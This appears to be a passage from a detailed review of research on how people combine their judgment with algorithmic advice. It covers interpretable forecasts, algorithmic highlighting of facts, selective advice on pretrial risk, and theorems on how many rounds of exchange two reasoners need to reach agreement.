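Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs people to decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that gave these employees recommendations. For half of the decisions, the recommendation was a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, it came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Brown describes the experiment in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

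Employees accepted the simple algorithm's recommendations less often than the machine-learning model's. In interviews, they said they looked for the reason behind a surprising number from the simple algorithm, found a story that seemed to explain it, and overruled the algorithm on that basis. They couldn't do this with the machine-learning model. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

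Overruling a three-week average can be sensible, since people who understand the formula can see that it ignores next week's holiday and correct for it. The comparison of cases in which both algorithms did equally well partly answers this objection. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which the researchers believe contributed to its acceptance. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to the simple algorithm being easier to understand.

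People corrected the clear model too little in the apartment experiments, but corrected the simple algorithm too much at Tapestry. The apartment model looked plausible because participants could follow its arithmetic and had little expertise. Tapestry's employees were specialists who had already formed a different view when they saw the recommendation. Seeing the formula may make newcomers more likely to accept a result and specialists more likely to dispute it, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

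More recent experiments suggest that the kind of detail people get matters. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong improved people's demand forecasts by telling them which inputs the algorithm used. In the house-price experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues, highlighting the features that people could not interpret themselves helped. Both displays showed people how the algorithm's information differed from their own, which someone needs to know in order to combine the two. The weights in the apartment experiments instead showed how the model had reached its number.

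### Showing only some of the facts

An algorithm can also help without making a prediction, by choosing which facts a person sees. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has access to every fact about a case but may show only a few to the person who decides. People can check a highlighted fact against the file, whereas a language model's summary might contain something false.

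The best facts for an algorithm to show a person depend on whether the person is "naive" and takes them at face value, or "sophisticated" and also draws conclusions from which facts the algorithm chose.

Suppose a house needs a new lock for $1,000, a new roof for $9,000, both or neither, with all four possibilities equally likely. A buyer can see only one of the two costs and has to estimate both. The error is the sum of the squares of the two mistakes, each measured in thousands of dollars. One rule always shows the roof cost. A second rule shows the lock cost if exactly one of the two needs replacing, and the roof cost otherwise.

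| Rule | Error of a naive buyer | Error of a sophisticated buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the roof | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Show the lock if exactly one needs replacing, otherwise the roof | 10.25 | 0 |

Under the second rule, a buyer is shown the lock only when exactly one of the lock and the roof needs replacing. A sophisticated buyer who learns that the lock is fine therefore knows that the roof needs replacing. A naive buyer learns only that the lock is fine, so they estimate the roof at $4,500, halfway between nothing and $9,000, and are wrong by $4,500 whether or not it needs replacing. The sophisticated buyer makes no error under this rule, so the gap between the two buyers grows without limit as the price of the roof rises.

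A hospital wouldn't design a screen around such a code, but a milder version is common. Suppose a patient has 100 test results, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being abnormal, and the doctor has time to read ten. The screen could show the same ten tests for every patient, or go through the tests in a fixed order and show the first ten abnormal results. The doctor then estimates how likely each of the 100 results is to be abnormal. The table gives the approximate total squared error of these estimates, using Guo and Spiess's formulas.

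| What the screen shows | Naive doctor | Sophisticated doctor |
|---|---|---|
| The same ten tests for every patient | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| The first ten abnormal results on the list | 9.6 | 8.0 |

Showing the abnormal results helps both doctors, since they would have guessed those results least accurately. The sophisticated doctor also realises that every test the screen skipped before the tenth abnormal one was normal. On average, she learns the results of about half the list this way.

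Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive people, who take the facts they see at face value. A sophisticated person, who understands the rule for choosing which facts to show, will do at least as well with it as a naive person, although another rule might have suited them much better. A designer can also find the best rule for naive people fairly easily if the screen shows only a few facts. Finding the best rule for sophisticated people is NP-hard in general, even if the screen shows only one fact, because each choice changes what all the others imply.

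Sometimes it is better to show a naive person nothing. Suppose a machine has fault A, fault B or no fault, and each is equally likely. If it has no fault, a screen could truthfully report that fault A is absent. A naive technician would then raise the probability of fault B from a third to a half, and the squared error would rise from 0.22 to 0.25. Reporting that both faults are absent would solve the problem, but the screen has room for only one fact.

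### How well highlighting works on real homes

Guo and Spiess used survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis to see how much highlighting could achieve. They simulated a naive reader who knew how 44 characteristics usually vary together. The reader had to estimate the market value, which the screen never showed, and everything else the screen left out. An error of 1 is the error of a reader who saw no facts about the home.

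| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Ten facts chosen for each home gave a better result than all 43. When the algorithm could stop as soon as another fact would increase the error, it typically stopped after 25, and the error fell to 0.13.

These figures overstate what a real system could do, because the algorithm in the simulation had access to each home's market value and could pick the facts that would push the reader's estimate towards it. For a home worth more than its features suggest, for example, it could show the large garden and leave out the old boiler. Ten selected facts could therefore be better than all 43. A real system would have only a prediction of the value, and if that prediction was wrong, its choice of facts would push the reader towards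 the wrong number. Choosing facts for each home separately could still be worthwhile, but the gain would probably be smaller than in the table.

Drawing conclusions from the algorithm's choice of facts did not help on the real data either. With one fact for each home, the sophisticated reader had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the naive reader. The sophisticated reader relied on a simplified statistical model of the housing market, and Guo and Spiess attribute the poor result to the mismatch between that model and the real data. A person who asks why they are seeing a fact can also go wrong if they misunderstand how the algorithm chooses. The study used only simulated readers, so it did not test how real buyers or doctors would interpret the facts an algorithm shows them.

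### Advising only when it is likely to help

An algorithm can also give no advice on some cases. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants estimated the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their release before trial. Each participant judged 50 defendants and gave their own estimate first. A risk algorithm also made an estimate for each defendant, and a second algorithm compared the two and decided whether to show the participant the risk algorithm's estimate. Participants could revise their own estimate only if they were shown the algorithm's.

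In this arrangement the algorithm receives the person's judgment, which the tool at the Allegheny hotline never does. The researchers had trained the second algorithm on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to recognise when the advice was likely to be more accurate than the person. They compared this arrangement with four others. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, so higher is better. The last column shows how often participants adopted the exact figure advised when it differed from their own estimate.

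| When participants saw advice | Score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the second algorithm chose to show it | 0.781 | 74% |
| Whenever it was in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The risk algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The result in the last row isn't achievable, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much choosing cases better could help. The second algorithm showed advice on 37 percent of the cases and made the right choice 74 percent of the time. Its advantage over always showing advice is statistically clear but small.

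These participants even did better than the risk algorithm on another measure, which subtracts the plain difference instead of its square. But that measure rewards people for understating risks. If a defendant has a 30 percent chance of violating the terms, an honest estimate of 30 percent scores 0.58 on average, while an estimate of zero scores 0.70.

The second algorithm's training probably had a similar flaw. In its training examples, the advice counted as better whenever it was closer than the person's estimate to what happened. About 70 percent of the defendants in the data had complied, so when a person's estimate was lower than the advice, the estimate was usually closer. An algorithm trained this way will tend not to give advice when people's estimates are low, even if they are too low.

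The errors are consistent with this. Noti and Chen classified estimates above 30 percent as high risk. With constant advice, participants gave low-risk estimates for 42 percent of the defendants who later violated the terms and high-risk estimates for 38 percent of those who complied. With selective advice, these figures were 51 percent and 23 percent. In a group of 1,000 defendants of whom 300 will violate the terms, selective advice would lead to about 29 more missed violations and 106 fewer false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed violation is than a false alarm.

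The table also shows that people adopted advice much more often when they didn't always receive it. Better timing can't be the only explanation, because this was true even when the advice appeared at random. In the random group, participants who happened to see advice less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen suggest that people value rare advice more and get used to constant advice. Participants may also have taken the appearance of advice as a sign that their first estimate was wrong, much as a sophisticated reader draws conclusions from the choice of facts. That conclusion would have been unfounded in the random group. This group followed the advice more than people who received it every time, but did worse.

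Constant advice also influenced the estimates that people made before seeing it. Without any advice, participants gave a risk of zero in 10.5 percent of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The risk algorithm never predicted zero. People who saw its advice on every case began to imitate it and learned to avoid zero almost entirely, which meant giving up a judgment they were good at. People with selective advice still predicted zero in 11 percent of cases.

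The participants were members of the public, and judges might respond differently. But a judge uses such a tool for years instead of 50 cases, so this kind of imitation would have far more time to develop. Guo and Spiess cite a 2025 model by Noti and colleagues that accounts for such learning when choosing which facts to show. The facts that lead to the best decision today are not always the ones that teach a person most for later cases, so the best schedule for showing facts has to balance the two.

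## How many rounds of exchange agreement takes

The participants in Noti and Chen's experiment could respond to the algorithm's estimate only once. If both sides kept responding, each new estimate might reveal a little more about the evidence behind it. No fixed rule for combining a single pair of probabilities is reliable, but a longer exchange might lead a doctor and an algorithm to the right answer without either sharing any inputs.

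### Taking turns

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two ideal reasoners who share a prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities if they had seen no evidence. Suppose they see different evidence about a patient and each estimate the chance of a disease. If both estimates are common knowledge (each reasoner knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), the estimates must be equal, even if neither reasoner knows what the other's evidence is.

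Two sides with different estimates can reach agreement by taking turns. One announces an estimate, the other revises their own in response and announces it, and so on. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this ends in agreement after a finite number of messages if the number of possible situations is finite.

Suppose a doctor can recognise three sets of symptoms, A, B and C, and an algorithm can recognise three patterns in the records, 1, 2 and 3. All nine combinations are equally common, and the doctor and the algorithm both have the disease rate for each.

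| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms A | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| Symptoms B | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Symptoms C | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A patient has symptoms A and pattern 1, so anyone who knew both would put the risk at 90 percent.

1. The doctor reports 50 percent, the average of row A. Row B has the same average, so the algorithm can rule out only C.
2. The algorithm averages rows A and B in its own column and reports 60 percent. It would have reported 60 percent for pattern 2 as well, but 30 percent for pattern 3, so the doctor can rule out pattern 3.
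3. The doctor averages the two remaining cells in row A and reports 75 percent. With symptoms B it would have been 45 percent, so the algorithm can now identify the symptoms as A.
4. The algorithm reports 90 percent. With pattern 2 it would have reported 60 percent, so the doctor now knows the pattern and agrees.

When the doctor reports 75 percent, they expect the algorithm to answer either 90 or 60 percent, which average 75. The computer scientist Aaronson explains in *The Complexity of Agreement* that an ideal reasoner who has just announced an estimate should always expect the other side's next estimate to match it on average. Most human arguments don't go like this. If Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Alice replies that it is 90 percent, she should, as an ideal reasoner, expect Bob to move to about 90 percent.

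### How long the conversation can last

Aaronson suspected that such conversations might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest people still disagree. He proved the opposite. Suppose the two sides want their estimates to be within ε of each other in all but a share δ of cases. Taking turns achieves this after at most

1/(δε²) messages.

The limit is 2,000 messages for a gap of at most ten percentage points in 95 percent of cases (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), whether each side knows ten facts or ten million. Exact agreement has no such limit, and in the worst case both sides would have to pass on everything they know.

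The proof tracks the average squared estimate over all possible cases. Someone who replies to an estimate can use both that estimate and their own evidence, which raises the average by exactly the mean squared difference between the estimate and the reply. In the example, the average rises from 0.170 to 0.183, 0.213 and finally 0.223. As long as the two sides are more than ε apart in at least a share δ of cases, each message adds more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so the disagreement can't last more than 1/(δε²) messages.

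An estimate can have any number of decimal places, so even a few messages could carry a lot of information. Aaronson therefore also considered messages of only two bits. Each side reports whether its estimate is high, medium or low compared with that of an imaginary listener who hears the whole conversation but has no other evidence. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), so for a fixed δ, two sides can come within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. The proven bound is much looser, at 3,072/(δε²), or about six million messages for the same ε and δ, but Aaronson did not try to reduce it.

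Taking turns can be needlessly slow. In one of Aaronson's examples, it takes almost 1/ε² messages because every message that settles one disagreement creates another. The two sides could instead agree after one short message each if they sent many facts at once and added more noise to each successive fact. For protocols in general, the best lower limit Aaronson could prove grows only with log(1/ε), or a few bits when ε = 0.1.

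These results depend on the shared prior. The algorithm could learn something from the doctor's "50 percent" only because it had the whole table and an accurate model of how the doctor would use it. If either side's reasoning had been opaque to the other, they would have learned much less from each other's numbers. The table would also be impossibly large in practice, since 10,000 yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. Aaronson describes a method for reasoners with limited computing power, but he concedes that it isn't practical, because the work it requires grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/ε⁶ alone is a million when ε = 0.1.

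### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same limit from a much weaker assumption. In its model, a doctor and an algorithm discuss one patient a day. They take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and then learn the outcome. Neither needs a prior or any knowledge of how the other reasons.

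Both sides must instead be "conversation calibrated". Take all the days on which the doctor said 40 percent in a certain round and the algorithm answered 60 percent. The patient should have had the disease on 60 percent of those days. In general, for every round and every pair of consecutive statements v′ and v,

sum of (v − y) over the days on which one side said v′ and the other answered v = 0

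where y is 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. An ideal reasoner would also be right on average after every possible conversation, which is far more demanding. If both sides round to the nearest ten percent, there are 121 possible pairs of consecutive statements but about 26 billion possible conversations of ten statements.

The weaker condition is enough because each calibrated reply that changes the prediction also makes it more accurate. On the days in the example, the average squared error is 0.28 for the doctor's 40 percent and 0.24 for the algorithm's 60 percent. The error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements can't continue indefinitely. Over a long enough series of days, the two sides agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, and their final predictions are more accurate than either side's first ones.

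Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that is approximately conversation calibrated, whatever the other side does, but the method can't be applied to the doctor. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were probably not conversation calibrated, because middling predictions tended to move them in the wrong direction. A hospital could check its doctors by recording their revised estimates and the outcomes. For the same check, the Allegheny hotline would have to wait two years to learn whether each child had entered care.

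In another version, the two sides name the action they think best, such as a scan or an operation, instead of giving probabilities. They stop when each considers the other's proposal at most ε worse than its own, on a scale of benefit from 0 to 1. The algorithm must know how much the doctor values each possible result. With a suitable form of calibration, they stop within 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days.

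Ideal reasoners with a shared and correct prior meet these conditions automatically. Collina and colleagues therefore also give an upper bound on the length of a single conversation between two such reasoners, and this bound holds with probability 1 − δ. In the table, d is the number of quantities the reasoners predict.

| What the two sides exchange | Limit on messages | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, d = 1 | Same, with d = 10 |
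|---|---|---|---|
| Full predictions | 3d/(ε²δ) | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Best action only | 3/(2εδ) + 1 | 301 | 301 |

These are upper limits, and actual conversations can be much shorter. The doctor and the algorithm in the nine-cell example needed only four messages. For a single probability, Aaronson's limit of 2,000 is lower than 6,000. The limits fall quickly if the two sides accept a looser agreement, to 375 and 38 with ε = δ = 0.2 and d = 1.

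ε measures different things in the two rows, so naming actions isn't necessarily 20 times as fast as exchanging predictions. A doctor who puts the risk at 60 percent and an algorithm that puts it at 90 percent may both recommend treatment. The exchange can then end because they agree on what to do today, even though they still disagree about the risk.

### Agreement without the answer

Two sides can also agree immediately and learn nothing. Suppose a caller tells a hotline screener whether a child's father has moved out. Only the algorithm has the records that show whether he endangered or protected the child. The child is at risk if a dangerous father is still there or if a protective father has left. All four combinations are equally common.

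| | Father was a danger | Father was protective |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the home | At risk | Safe |
| Moved out | Safe | At risk |

The screener's fact alone leaves the risk at 50 percent, and so does the algorithm's. Both report 50 percent, so they agree and stop. More rounds wouldn't help, because each would have reported 50 percent whatever they knew. But if the algorithm sent one bit, "he was a danger", the screener would know the answer.

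This is a version of an example in *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), where each side holds one random bit and the outcome is whether the bits differ. It satisfies every requirement of the agreement theorems. The estimates are calibrated, and the two sides agree as quickly as possible. The doctor and the algorithm in the nine-cell example did better because different facts eventually led them to report different numbers.

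The same paper gives conditions under which a conversation does pool what the two sides know. It measures success against a chosen class of joint rules, which could use both sides' inputs if someone had them all. The class might contain all weighted sums of those inputs, for example. Each side also has a class of rules that use only its own inputs. There are two main conditions:

- Weak learning: whenever some joint rule predicts better than always guessing the average, some rule that uses only one side's inputs must also do so, even if only slightly.
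- No conversation swap regret: take all the days on which the doctor said 40 percent and the algorithm answered 60 percent. No rule in the algorithm's own class would have predicted better on those days than its answer did. The same must hold for every other pair of statements, and for the doctor.

If both conditions hold and the conversation is long enough, the final predictions are about as accurate over time as the best joint rule. The hotline example fails the weak-learning condition, because a joint rule is always right but neither fact alone improves on 50 percent. The weak-learning condition is more general than the one in earlier work by Frongillo and colleagues, which required the two sides' information to be "substitutes". This roughly means that each side's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's. The hotline example fails that condition too, because each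 fact is worth more to someone who already has the other.

Once ideal reasoners with a shared prior agree, their estimate is at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of all their inputs. This holds for any shared prior. It is consistent with the hotline example, where the best weighted sum is 50 percent for every family.

Many useful facts mean something on their own. In the pneumonia example, the patient's history halves the odds whatever the X-ray shows, so exchanging estimates could convey it. The exchange may fail to convey facts whose meaning depends on something only the other side knows. It is also doubtful that a person could meet the second condition, which requires them to have found the best rule in their class for every pair of statements. Two hospitals that each train a model on their own data could come much closer to meeting it.

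### More questions and more parties

The guarantees above limit how long agreement can take. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, looks for the minimum communication that any protocol needs for N people and AI systems to agree on M separate questions. Each question might be how well an outcome satisfies a particular human value.

Nayebi's general result is that some problems require at least on the order of

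M × N² × log(1/ε) bits,

even if all the parties reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. "On the order of" hides a constant, so the formula shows how fast the cost grows rather than the cost itself. Going from two parties and one question to ten parties and 100 questions multiplies it by 2,500. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. For one doctor and one algorithm discussing one probability, this general result is no obstacle.

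The proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) is based on a problem in which each party holds one number and must estimate the sum. A more precise estimate requires more precise information about the other numbers, and each halving of ε takes another bit. The parties share a prior here, so the need for communication doesn't come from conflicting beliefs.

The N² factor seems to depend on how messages travel. Nine of ten parties could send their rounded numbers to the tenth, which could then send each of them the average. That takes 18 messages instead of the 90 needed if everyone writes to everyone else. Unless the rules forbid such a go-between, the communication needed for this problem grows with N, not N². The growth with M is more convincing, but only for unrelated questions. If the answer to one question helps to predict the next, the parties may need fewer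 bits.

Nayebi raises the lower limits by making further assumptions. In the table, ν is the distance between the parties' priors, here at most 1, and D is the number of possible situations in the simplest question.

| Assumptions about the exchange | Bits required, on the order of |
|---|---|
| None | MN² log(1/ε) |
| The parties' beliefs don't end up further apart than they began | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
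| Each bit shifts the evidence by a limited factor, and the parties first construct a common prior by a particular method | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

The second row is barely higher than the first, because ν adds at most 1 to a term that is already 3.3 when ε = 0.1. The third row can be enormous, because D doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact. But it also requires the parties' initial knowledge to fit together in a special way, and the Dν term disappears if they already share a prior.

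Ideal reasoners can still always reach agreement, even without a common prior. Nayebi proves they need at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is now the number of situations in the most complicated question.

Nayebi gives an example in which two parties with limited computing power share a prior and only have to come within 0.5 of each other half of the time. One method guarantees this in a number of steps that has about 19 trillion digits, but this doesn't show that agreement must take so long. Two parties who always said 50 percent would meet the target without exchanging anything. The number is so large because their conversation must also be hard to distinguish from one between ideal reasoners.

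Rare events are a more realistic problem. Parties that learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random examples will need about a million draws to find a disagreement over something that happens once in a million cases. Nayebi recommends that people agree on a small set of values for AI systems and concentrate on the situations most important for safety, instead of covering everything. The result on rare events supports the second part of this advice well, but it applies only to methods that use random examples.

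### Requirements set by the user

All these protocols treat the person and the algorithm as equals who must agree. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, object that the person is responsible for the decision and can stop listening at any time. They limit how often the AI system may fail the person in each of two ways, rather than requiring agreement.

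In each round, the person lists the answers they consider possible, and the AI system responds with its own list. Both can add text, so the screener in the earlier example could write that the father has moved out. "Counterfactual harm" occurs when the person's list includes the right answer but the AI's list leaves it out. A "complementarity" error occurs when both lists leave it out. Complementarity usually has a broader meaning.

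The user decides what counts as having the right answer. For example, the answer might have to be on the person's latest list, on any of their lists so far, or on both of their last two lists. The user also sets a target for how often each kind of error may happen.

The AI system gives every possible answer a probability. An answer goes on its list if 1 minus that probability is no higher than a threshold. In the experiments, one threshold applied to answers on the person's latest list and another to the rest. After each case, the software learns the right answer and adjusts each threshold, which can't go below zero:

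new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − target)

The error is 1 if that kind of error happened and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5 percent and η = 0.1, an error raises the threshold by 0.095, and a case without one lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance out when one case in 20 has an error. After T cases, the error rate is at most (1 + η)/(ηT) above the target, so after 1,000 cases it is at most 6.1 percent.

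This guarantee holds no matter how the person behaves or how poor the AI model is, because a high enough threshold puts every possible answer on the list. A bad model could therefore meet the targets with lists too long to be useful. The limit applies to all cases together, so if a person has the right answer in half of them, a 5 percent limit allows the AI system to leave it out in one in ten of those. The guarantee covers only the AI's lists, so researchers needed experiments to find out how the lists affect people's decisions.

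Noorani and colleagues first used one language model to simulate the person and another to act as the assistant. The simulated person saw a synthetic patient's basic details and a few symptoms, while the assistant saw other evidence. The simulated person abandoned correct diagnoses more often when the researchers allowed more counterfactual harm, and recovered from wrong ones more often when they set a stricter complementarity target.

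They then recruited 50 people for 1,000 short interactions. Each participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant that had analysed a noisy version of the picture showed its own list. The participant saw the picture again for half a second and revised the guess, the assistant updated its list, and the participant gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three settings:

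| Setting | Target for counterfactual harm | Target for complementarity errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

In setting A, participants whose first range included the right number abandoned it in 5.1 percent of trials without counterfactual harm and in 35.3 percent of trials with it. In setting B, participants who had missed the right number found it in 35.8 percent of trials when the assistant's list included it and in 6.4 percent when it didn't. These differences probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because the assistant will have left out the right number more often for pictures that people also find harder.

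Random assignment makes the comparison between settings fairer. Participants abandoned correct answers more often in setting B than in setting A, and recovered from wrong ones more often in setting A than in setting C. However, each setting had only about 17 people, and all of them had an assistant. Some of their corrections may have come from seeing the picture a second time.

The exchange lasted only two rounds, far fewer than the agreement theorems allow for, but the assistant still changed people's answers. The method needs a set of possible answers to choose from, so it suits a diagnosis or a count but not a caseworker's open-ended question about how best to help a family.
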